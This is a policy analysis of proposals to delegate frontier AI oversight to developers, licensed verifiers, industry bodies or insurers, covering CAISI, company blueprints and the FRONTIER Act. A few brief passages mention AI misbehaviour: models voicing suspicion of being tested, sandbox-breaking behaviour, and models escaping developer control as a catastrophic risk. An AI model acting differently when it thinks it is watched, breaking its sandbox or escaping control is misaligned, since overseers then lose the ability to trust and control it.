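# Delegating public oversight of frontier AI to private developers under revocable, audited mandates

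## What it means to delegate oversight to the companies being overseen

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computing used to train them. A few companies, usually called developers or labs, build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A government that wants some control over the dangers of these models can regulate the companies directly, or it can let a private body do part of the work on the public's behalf. The second approach is called delegation. A public authority hands over one of its powers under a set of terms called a mandate. Proposals for delegation multiplied in 2026. They differ most in who would receive the power, and some would give it to the developers themselves.

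Much of an overseer's work leads up to deciding whether a finished model is safe to release. OpenAI reached that point with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The company had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards and had concluded that the model stayed below the "Cyber Critical" level in OpenAI's own rulebook, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. The US government then asked it to wait. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave the authorities their details, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to the testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, ran further tests while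 OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available in July.

It remains unclear who made the decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given a green light. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that timing and scope are entirely up to the companies.

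### Four powers and three possible holders

Overseeing a model's release involves four powers: setting the standard the model must meet, testing the model against it, deciding on release, and punishing a breach. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote the standard, shared the testing with CAISI and, according to the White House, decided on release alone. No federal licensing rule existed for it to break. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that independent evaluators today can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

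One company can hold most of these powers at once. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, describes how this works. The company assesses catastrophic risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework it wrote itself. Its staff run most of the tests, and outside groups, some of them government bodies, run others. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then receives the findings and makes the final determination on risk. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to a small number of partners for cyber defence. Its policy had not required this, so the most consequential choice in the process fell outside the written standard.

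Governments could delegate oversight power to a developer, an industry body or an outside firm with a government licence. The usual model for an industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the US brokerage industry and oversees brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the American debate, the licensed outside firm is known as an independent verification organisation (IVO). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as an expert-led body that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria. Under its proposal, lawmakers would decide which systems need checking, and the IVO would have no say over which risks call for regulation.

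How the powers fall depends on the regime:

| Power | Self-regulation | Enforced self-regulation | Licensed verification | Direct government regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Developer or industry body | Developer writes, government approves | Government, often borrowing from standards bodies | Government |
| Testing | Developer, or testers it invites | Developer, subject to government checks | Licensed verifier | Government |
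| Deciding on release | Developer | Developer, within the approved rules | Developer, unless the law requires a pass first | Government |
| Punishing breach | Industry body at most | Government | Government | Government |

In both self-regulation and enforced self-regulation, the developer drafts the rules and runs the tests, but only the enforced variant lets a public authority overrule a developer that breaks a rule or writes a poor one. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models while they are running, ranks industry self-regulation weakest of the four settings it considers. An industry group can bind its members, but it has no power over a company that declines to join or a user who modifies a freely available model.

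Most existing rules nonetheless sit towards the left of the table. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions, 90 of which provide for self-assessment. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, though some of those leave the choice open.

### A licence to build and a mandate to judge

A licence and a mandate are different kinds of permission, though public debate often confuses them. A licence lets its holder carry on an activity for the holder's own purposes, such as driving, while a mandate lets its holder exercise a public power, usually over somebody else. For example, a private garage has a mandate if the state authorises it to decide whether cars are fit for the road. A developer might hold a licence to build frontier models without any mandate, and under some proposals it would hold both.

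The difference between a licence and a mandate is clearest when the government revokes them. A developer that loses its licence must stop building or releasing models, while one that loses a mandate to test its own models may keep building them, but someone else does the testing. Revoking a mandate is milder for the company and so easier for a government to do, provided another tester exists. A verifier's licence lies between the two. It allows a firm to assess developers, and it carries public power only to the extent that a law attaches consequences to the firm's findings.

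In the United States, neither kind of permission governs the release of a model at federal level. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for AI models. Having disclaimed that power, the government cannot delegate it or take it back. American developers who judge their own models are therefore regulating themselves, even when federal officials encourage it. Officials did so in the autumn with the White House Accord, a pact with six developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the pact may lead to an industry self-regulatory organisation. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would change this by having the Commerce Department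 license verifiers.

The federal government can still act in the meantime. Ten days after signing an order against licensing, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company switched both off for all users. The administration relied on a trade power because it had no better one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which CAISI's evaluations apparently counted for little.

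### Scope, audit and revocation

Advocates of delegation respond to suspicion of it by proposing that the mandate have limits, that an outsider audit its use, and that the government be able to withdraw it.

A mandate can be limited in scope as well as duration. A developer might have the power to test whether its models help with cyberattacks, but not to set the pass mark or test for anything else. Kalkar and colleagues propose similarly strict boundaries for IVOs. A finding would apply only to a specified version of a system in specified uses, and would no longer serve as a general assurance once the developer updated the model or a customer used it for something else. The same reasoning applies to developers that test their own models, because trust earned on one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

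In an audit, an outsider checks whether claims are true and whether the mandate holder has followed the rules. The auditor examines the developer if it holds the mandate, but if a licensed verifier holds it, someone must examine the verifier as well. Either way, the auditor needs access, which developers currently control. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns about the results. An audit in the full sense would require taking those choices away from the audited company.

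To revoke a mandate, an authority needs the legal right to withdraw it, audit evidence that would justify doing so, and a successor to take over the work. If nobody else can test a frontier model competently, an authority that revokes a developer's testing mandate must either hold up every release or let models out untested, and the developer knows this. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop power that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and the same could be said of an untested power to revoke.

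### Why governments consider it

Governments are interested in delegating oversight mainly because they lack the means to do it themselves. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A federal loan spread over two years brings the total to about $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill that the House science committee approved would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

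Figures for CAISI's staff are less certain. The Next Web put the number at fewer than 200, which may be true, but the actual number is probably far lower. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, and at that rate $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, says only that its teams are small. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff by its own count, and Transformer reports that it has over three times CAISI's total staff and almost six times its funding.

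CAISI's legal position is weaker still. Congress has not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name, lists functions including voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of national security risks. By May 2026, five large developers had agreed to let the office test models before release, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on versions with reduced safeguards. But The Next Web found that any of the five could withdraw at will, and that the office could neither subpoena documents nor block a release. The June order gave classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury and two security agencies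 rather than to CAISI, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

Politics has weakened the office further. The White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. By late June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had written to two senior officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI still had no permanent head, was still not publishing, and was reporting informally to the White House.

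The companies spend far more than CAISI. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Those commitments stretch over many years, so a comparison with CAISI's annual budget is rough, but no plausible adjustment closes the gap. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee that the experts needed for testing can easily earn more in the private sector. Officials also lack information. IFP says they receive infrequent and sanitised briefings about models whose abilities the companies keep secret for competitive reasons. Time is short as well, since the voluntary framework in the June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners.

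Money is the easiest of these shortages to fix. IFP's $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, and Britain has built a respected testing institute without giving it any direct regulatory power. A lack of funds is therefore a poor reason to delegate oversight permanently. A lack of access and expertise is a better reason, because the developer trains the model, sees it first and employs many of the people who understand it. But the same shortages weaken the safeguards, because an office that cannot test a model will struggle to audit someone else's test and cannot easily take over the work if the mandate is revoked.

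### Judging one's own case

The main objection to giving developers the power is the old principle of justice that nobody should judge their own case. A developer earns money from a release but bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong, and its investors have already put in money expecting it to move fast. Kalkar and colleagues complain of companies that "grade their own homework", and Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that an organisation building a system cannot be the only one to decide whether it is safe enough.

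The objection applies even to developers acting in good faith, because test results can need so much interpretation that it matters a good deal who interprets them. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had outgrown many of its most objective tests, that its conclusions rested increasingly on subjective judgement, and that late in the process it had found oversights which could have led it to underestimate the model. The problem persists with newer models. In November 2026, after three outside organisations had tested the underlying model, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.2's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the two versions of that model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any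 other recent Claude model did, which by the company's own account makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale when no rule required it to, which is evidence that a company can act against its immediate commercial interest. But it is weak evidence that the company will do so again under different management or with a rival a month ahead, and no outsider could have required it to hold the model back.

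Giving the power to another private body reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. The members of an industry body compete with one another but share an interest in light rules. An outside verifier has no model to sell, but if developers choose and pay it, it resembles the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers they rated. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy. The conflict also matters more for some of the four powers than for others. A second team with the same access can check a developer's test by repeating it, but a decision to release a model is harder to correct because the model may already be in use by the time anyone has reviewed the decision.

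## Proposals for sharing oversight between government and private bodies

Most published designs address the developer's conflict of interest by placing a private body between the company and the government. They differ in how much that body may decide, who hires it, and what a developer gets for submitting to it.

### Regulatory markets

The earliest of these proposals is *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first circulated in December 2019. Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. They saw large amounts of private money going into AI while regulation relied on small public budgets and officials with little technical training. They proposed a market that would pay engineers to invent better ways to regulate.

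A government decides what outcome it wants. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome. Companies must hire one of these regulators, but they may choose which one and may switch. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them. The government audits the results, and it can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose methods don't achieve the outcome.

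Clark and Hadfield argue that this is not self-regulation, because a company would follow an outside firm's procedures instead of its own. They expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, which the licence fixes. That works only if the government can measure the outcome, as it can with frequent events like car accidents but not with catastrophes that have not yet happened.

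*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the later version, applies the idea to a rare disaster, using the example of a frontier model helping someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would grant licences based on whether a company's work justifies high confidence that attackers could not use the model to produce dangerous toxins, and the panel would decide what "high confidence" means. This replaces the outcome with an expert judgement about methods. The government would therefore need some of the same scarce expertise that the market was meant to supply, and Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme eases the recruiting problem without removing it.

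They still want the government to set the goal, because they think industry standards bodies, the usual alternative, should not settle political questions. Engineers could safely write the rules for steam boilers because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what makes an algorithm fair. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, a business adopts objectives such as fairness and works out for itself what they require.

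The small number of companies building frontier models is a more awkward problem. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies, but at the frontier there might be more regulators than developers. They concede that a sector with two or three companies could hardly sustain competing regulators. They hope for a global market in which one private regulator holds licences from many countries, and a developer picks the regulator whose licences cover the places where it wants to sell. That would let smaller countries benefit from larger countries' checks, but it would not increase the number of frontier developers available as customers.

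### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows heavily from regulatory markets but makes joining voluntary. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, offers developers protection from tort liability, the civil law under which injured people sue for damages. The scheme would run as follows:

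1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry.
2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may apply to a body for certification, and the body audits it once a year.
4. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
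5. The developer loses that immunity if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws the certificate.
6. The commission audits and re-licenses the bodies periodically, and it can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

Ball's outline does not specify who would pay the certifiers, though the fact that developers would choose among them suggests that developers would pay. The outline also gives private bodies more power than regulatory markets do. They would write the standards, while the commission would judge only whether applicants were technically capable of the work and would have no broad power to make rules. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set measurable targets later, once they had data on real incidents.

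Revoking a body's licence would strip the legal protection from every developer it had certified. Ball intends this to deter developers from choosing lax certifiers, since a careful company could lose its own immunity because of another client's disaster. But the penalty would be hard to use. If one body had certified three of the five leading developers, the commission could punish it only by exposing all three to lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct.

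The immunity is the most contentious part. Ball argues that a phone company is not liable for frauds committed by phone, and that almost any harm is foreseeable to a company selling something as general as intelligence. Ball also argues that without immunity, judges and juries with no technical training would end up writing the first safety standards. But with it, people injured by a misused model would lose their claim against its developer because a private body had approved the company. Ball offers softer versions, such as immunity only below a set level of damage, perhaps $500 million, or a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant could rebut. No version covers harm from a developer's own use of its models.

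Fathom, a nonprofit with which Ball is affiliated, promotes a closely related scheme called independent verification organisations. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets the outcome standards, as in regulatory markets, and developers opt in. Lawmakers in several states have taken up versions of the scheme.

Ball's thinking had shifted by the summer of 2026. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes that licensed auditors begin by checking whether each developer follows its own safety framework. Developers would write the standards they are audited against, at least at first. Ball concedes that this is a fair criticism but argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading labs are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside them would learn enough over a few years to agree on best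 practice. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with legal protection or public contracts. The essay discloses that Ball was about to join OpenAI.

### Licensing the developers themselves

A government could also license developers directly, without a private body, an idea that drew much discussion in 2023. In the milder form, a company would need a licence to release a frontier model widely and would have to show that it had met safety standards, much as a drug maker must before selling a medicine. In the stricter form, the company would need a licence before training the model. The argument for the stricter form is that thieves can steal a model before release and that the developer's own staff may already be using it. Licensing at the development stage has precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test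 flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and submit to inspection.

Under either form, the developer would do much of the testing, outside experts would scrutinise it, and the government would judge the result and could withdraw the licence. The licence would let the developer operate without giving any private body a public power. Licensing is therefore the clearest solution to the problem of companies judging themselves, but it also demands the most of the state, because officials who cannot assess a safety case will tend to rely on the applicant's account of it. Strict licences may also protect incumbents from smaller rivals that are less able to afford the paperwork.

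### What the companies propose

The three leading American developers want quite different things. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) asks Congress to turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into one federal law and then override state laws covering the same risks. Developers would publish their own safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine developers periodically. Their first priority would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

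OpenAI would gain a single set of national rules and still decide whether to release its models. Unlike Ball in 2025, it does not ask for immunity, and its blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours.

The deadline rule has drawn the sharpest criticism. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that reuses OpenAI's title, points out that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan would prefer a limited extension when an evaluation is late. OpenAI's plan postpones the requirement until CAISI is ready, but CAISI could easily fall behind on its present budget after a few busy months. Khan also doubts that private assessors are needed. They make sense when officials have too much work, but with roughly five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Another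 worry is that developers would have a large say in what the law treats as dangerous, because CAISI would develop its measures of self-improvement with them, using figures they supply.

Eight days later, Anthropic took the opposite view on blocking. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for legal power to stop dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Khan likens the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A company that asks for a government veto over its own products is accepting a real constraint, but Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its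 lead, which strict rules can do.

In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later be required for releasing a model in the United States. Of the three plans, only Hassabis's would give the central role to an industry body. FINRA guards against industry control by giving public governors a majority on its board, though Nguyen and colleagues note that these governors can develop conflicts of interest too.

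### Government as the central regulator

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give private verifiers a much smaller role. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would write a safety framework, as under OpenAI's plan, but the framework would have to meet binding federal standards. The regulator could raise the level of protection from one review to the next but never lower it.

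ARI would let private verifiers help judge whether a developer follows its framework, which is a technical check against a fixed text. It would never delegate the judgement of whether the framework is good enough, which is a decision about how much risk the public should bear. Other designs tend to combine the two judgements.

Even the compliance work would move to private verifiers slowly. Government examiners would do all of it at first. Once the regulator certified that there were enough competent verifiers for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer would face two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by a verifier it chose. In the last phase, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would replace the government examiner in most cases. Officials would still do some of the examinations in every field, so that they could reproduce a verifier's work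 and take over if the market failed. This directly addresses the problem of replacing a verifier whose mandate is revoked, which most of the other designs leave to competition.

Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer and require periodic rotation. Passing would not give a developer immunity, though complying with the federal rules would satisfy state rules that were no stricter. In an emergency, the government could immediately halt a model's training or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

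Ball and ARI disagree most about what the government lacks. Ball thinks it lacks competence, because agencies cannot match private salaries, buy computing power quickly or experiment with new kinds of audit. ARI thinks a properly funded regulator could be competent, though it would eventually run short of capacity. Britain's AI Security Institute supports ARI's view, since it shows that a state can hire the necessary experts. CAISI's recent history shows that the United States has not yet done so, and ARI's first phase cannot begin until it does.

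*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that someone must check whether each frontier model is safe before its release, and that a model that fails should stay off the market. It leaves open who should do the checking. CAISI would have clear authority and easier access to classified information. But government agencies can be slow, and a White House that controlled the agency could use it against a company it disliked. Sexton fears this because of the export order against Anthropic's Fable 5, which followed another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards rather than a systematic evaluation.

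Independent verification organisations might be faster than government and better insulated from politics. But they would have more trouble obtaining secrets, and because the labs would pay them, they could end up approving whatever the labs submit. Sexton adds that they would have little insulation from politics if a cabinet secretary still issued the final order, as would happen under the FRONTIER Act. Either approach would need a CAISI with at least $100 million a year, so the government would still have to pay for its own experts if it used private verifiers.

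### Who hires the referee

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects to all designs in which developers select and pay their certifiers. A verifier known for strictness will lose clients to more lenient ones. Competition, which was meant to improve oversight, would then weaken it. Field experiments with auditors in other industries give some support to this concern.

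In defence of these proposals, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence, and expect rival regulators to expose one another's cheating. Ball would add rules on personal independence, including the compulsory sale of shares in AI companies and a limit on the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Ball also expects large corporate customers and insurers to avoid uncertified developers, which would make a respected certificate valuable.

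These are reasonable safeguards, but the most important of them work only if someone notices lax testing. In credit rating, a bad judgement is eventually exposed when a borrower defaults. But a careless test for a catastrophic risk may look like a careful one for years, because in most years no catastrophe occurs either way. The safeguards are therefore stronger for common harms than for the rare ones that frontier oversight is mainly about.

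Changing who pays is a more direct remedy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. ARI's fund would also handle payment, but developers would pick at least one of their verifiers, so verifiers would still have some incentive to please them.

AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged the danger would lose its own money. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI's blog, explains that insurers act as private regulators because they want to offer cheap premiums and limit their losses. They therefore reward precautions and monitor the people they insure, as car insurers do with safety training and devices that record driving. An AI insurer would set conditions and arrange the tests, the developer would pay through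 its premium, and the insurer could end the arrangement by withdrawing cover. If the law required developers to have cover in order to operate, withdrawing it would be much like revoking a licence.

Insurers may not be ready to oversee AI developers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. A few frontier developers would be easier to inspect than thousands of businesses that use AI, but the losses would be harder to price because there is so little loss history. Insurers would probably need expert verifiers too, but those verifiers would work for a client that wants to know about problems.

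A very large disaster could also cost more than any insurer can pay, which gives insurers less reason to care about the worst cases. Trout (2024) proposes that the government provide the cover through a compulsory programme that charges each developer according to its risk, but acknowledges that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors who buy these bonds earn regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Regulators could require a minimum amount of such cover before licensing a developer.

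Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would instead address the conflict of interest by keeping all industry money out of the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for testing tools shared by all evaluators, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. For example, security researchers at RAND might work alongside a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would also commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome finding. This protects the pass mark better than insurance does, but it depends on a steady source of neutral money, which Nguyen and colleagues do not name.

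### Where each design puts the power

None of these designs gives a developer a formal mandate to judge its own models. OpenAI's comes closest in practice, because the developer writes its own framework, chooses its auditor and decides on release even after a bad evaluation. In Ball's 2026 version, the developer writes the first standard, a job the 2025 version gives to the certifier. The other designs delegate oversight to verifiers, insurers or an industry body, or keep it in government.

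| Design | Sets the standard | Tests | Pays | Can revoke | Developer gains | Who receives delegated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Government sets outcomes, private regulators set methods | Private regulators | Developer | Government, over regulators' licences | Choice of regulator | Verifiers only |
| Opt-in certification (Ball) | Private bodies | Private bodies | Not stated | Commission over bodies, bodies over certificates | Immunity for misuse by others | Verifiers only |
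| Audits of labs' own frameworks (Hyperdimensional) | Developer at first | Licensed auditors | Not stated | Not settled | Market access, legal protection or contracts | Verifiers, with the first standard left to developers |
| Developer licensing | Government, with expert advice | Developer, with outside scrutiny | Not settled | Government, over developers' licences | Permission to build or release | Nobody |
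| Federal blueprint (OpenAI) | Developer's framework under federal law, CAISI for assessments | CAISI and private assessors | Developer for audits, government for CAISI | Not settled for assessors; no power over releases | One national rulebook | Verifiers, with release left to developers |
| Industry body (Hassabis, as described by Nguyen and colleagues) | Industry-funded body | Same body | Industry | Not settled | Route to US release | Industry body |
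| Central regulator (ARI) | Government | Government, later with verifiers | Developers, through a public fund, for verifiers | Government, over accreditation | Credit towards equivalent state rules | Verifiers only, for compliance checks |
| Vetting by CAISI (Sexton) | Government | CAISI | Government | Government, over clearance | Predictable release decisions | Nobody |
| Vetting by IVOs (Sexton) | Not settled | Licensed verifiers | Developer | Government, over verifiers' licences | Predictable release decisions | Verifiers only |
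| Compulsory insurance (AI Frontiers) | Insurer, through its terms | Insurer or its experts | Developer, through premiums | Insurer, over cover | Cover for claims | Insurers |
| Separate funding (Nguyen and colleagues) | Body without industry money | Public-interest institutions | Neutral funds for standards, industry for tools | Not settled | A more credible assessment | Verifiers only |

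## Laws and bills that license private verifiers

Lawmakers have begun to turn some of these proposals into statute. The most detailed American text, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would have the Commerce Department license IVOs and require the largest developers to hire one. California has enacted a voluntary version, while the European Union has given its own officials the power to examine models.

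### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

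A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill sorts the developers of such models by their size over the previous three years, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
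| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The compliance auditor checks whether a developer has done what it promised in its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the first job to confirming that a student has answered the essay question and the second to judging whether the argument is sound. The FRONTIER Act would give the second job to a private body, whereas ARI's blueprint would keep it with the government.

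King also finds two gaps in the coverage. A developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company with no revenue could spend far more than $10 billion without needing an IVO. The government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would no longer cover those models. King would make either size test sufficient, let the government lower the threshold as well as raise it, and perhaps add a test based on what a model can do.

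### How a verifier would gain and lose its licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had carried it out, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

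To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure an acceptable level of risk mitigation in the models it assesses. Both findings are hard to make. An IVO's likely clients are a few very large developers, so a firm that specialised in this work might earn most of its income from the industry it must be independent of. Judging the plan requires someone in government who can tell a good test from a poor one, although the bill lets the Under Secretary convene expert panels for advice.

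Section 5 requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which means that the developer chooses it. The section does not specify who pays, but the developer presumably would, since the bill creates no public fund for the purpose. The bill is stricter about the compliance auditors that large developers hire. These auditors must not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write. Those regulations could copy the rules for auditors or go further, but the bill itself does not require a neutral payer, rotation or a cap on income from one client.

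The developer would have less control over what the IVO sees, because it would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, subject to narrow security rules. The IVO would have to disclose any material limit on its access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

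The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it verified have not achieved acceptable risk mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
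- it has failed to meet its obligations under section 5.

Under a defence to the fourth ground, an IVO keeps its licence if it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrective action, and the failure happened because the developer did not act on the advice. The IVO must prove all of this. The defence gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems in writing. It also gives a cautious verifier a reason to recommend every conceivable precaution, though a recommendation protects the IVO only if it would have fixed the actual problem.

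Revocation matters a great deal in this scheme because a careless verifier would risk little more than losing its business. The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The FRONTIER Act leaves developers open to suit, whereas Ball's 2025 proposal offered them immunity. Protecting verifiers probably makes it easier for new ones to enter the market, since few could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster.

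The bill has no procedure for replacing an IVO that loses its licence. It would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Congress could use these reports to see whether revocation had become impractical.

### Weighing benefit against catastrophe

An IVO would measure a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. It supplies no formula, but the natural reading is a comparison of expected values. If benefit B_i has probability p_i and catastrophic harm H_j has probability q_j, mitigation is acceptable when

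Σ p_i B_i > Σ q_j H_j.

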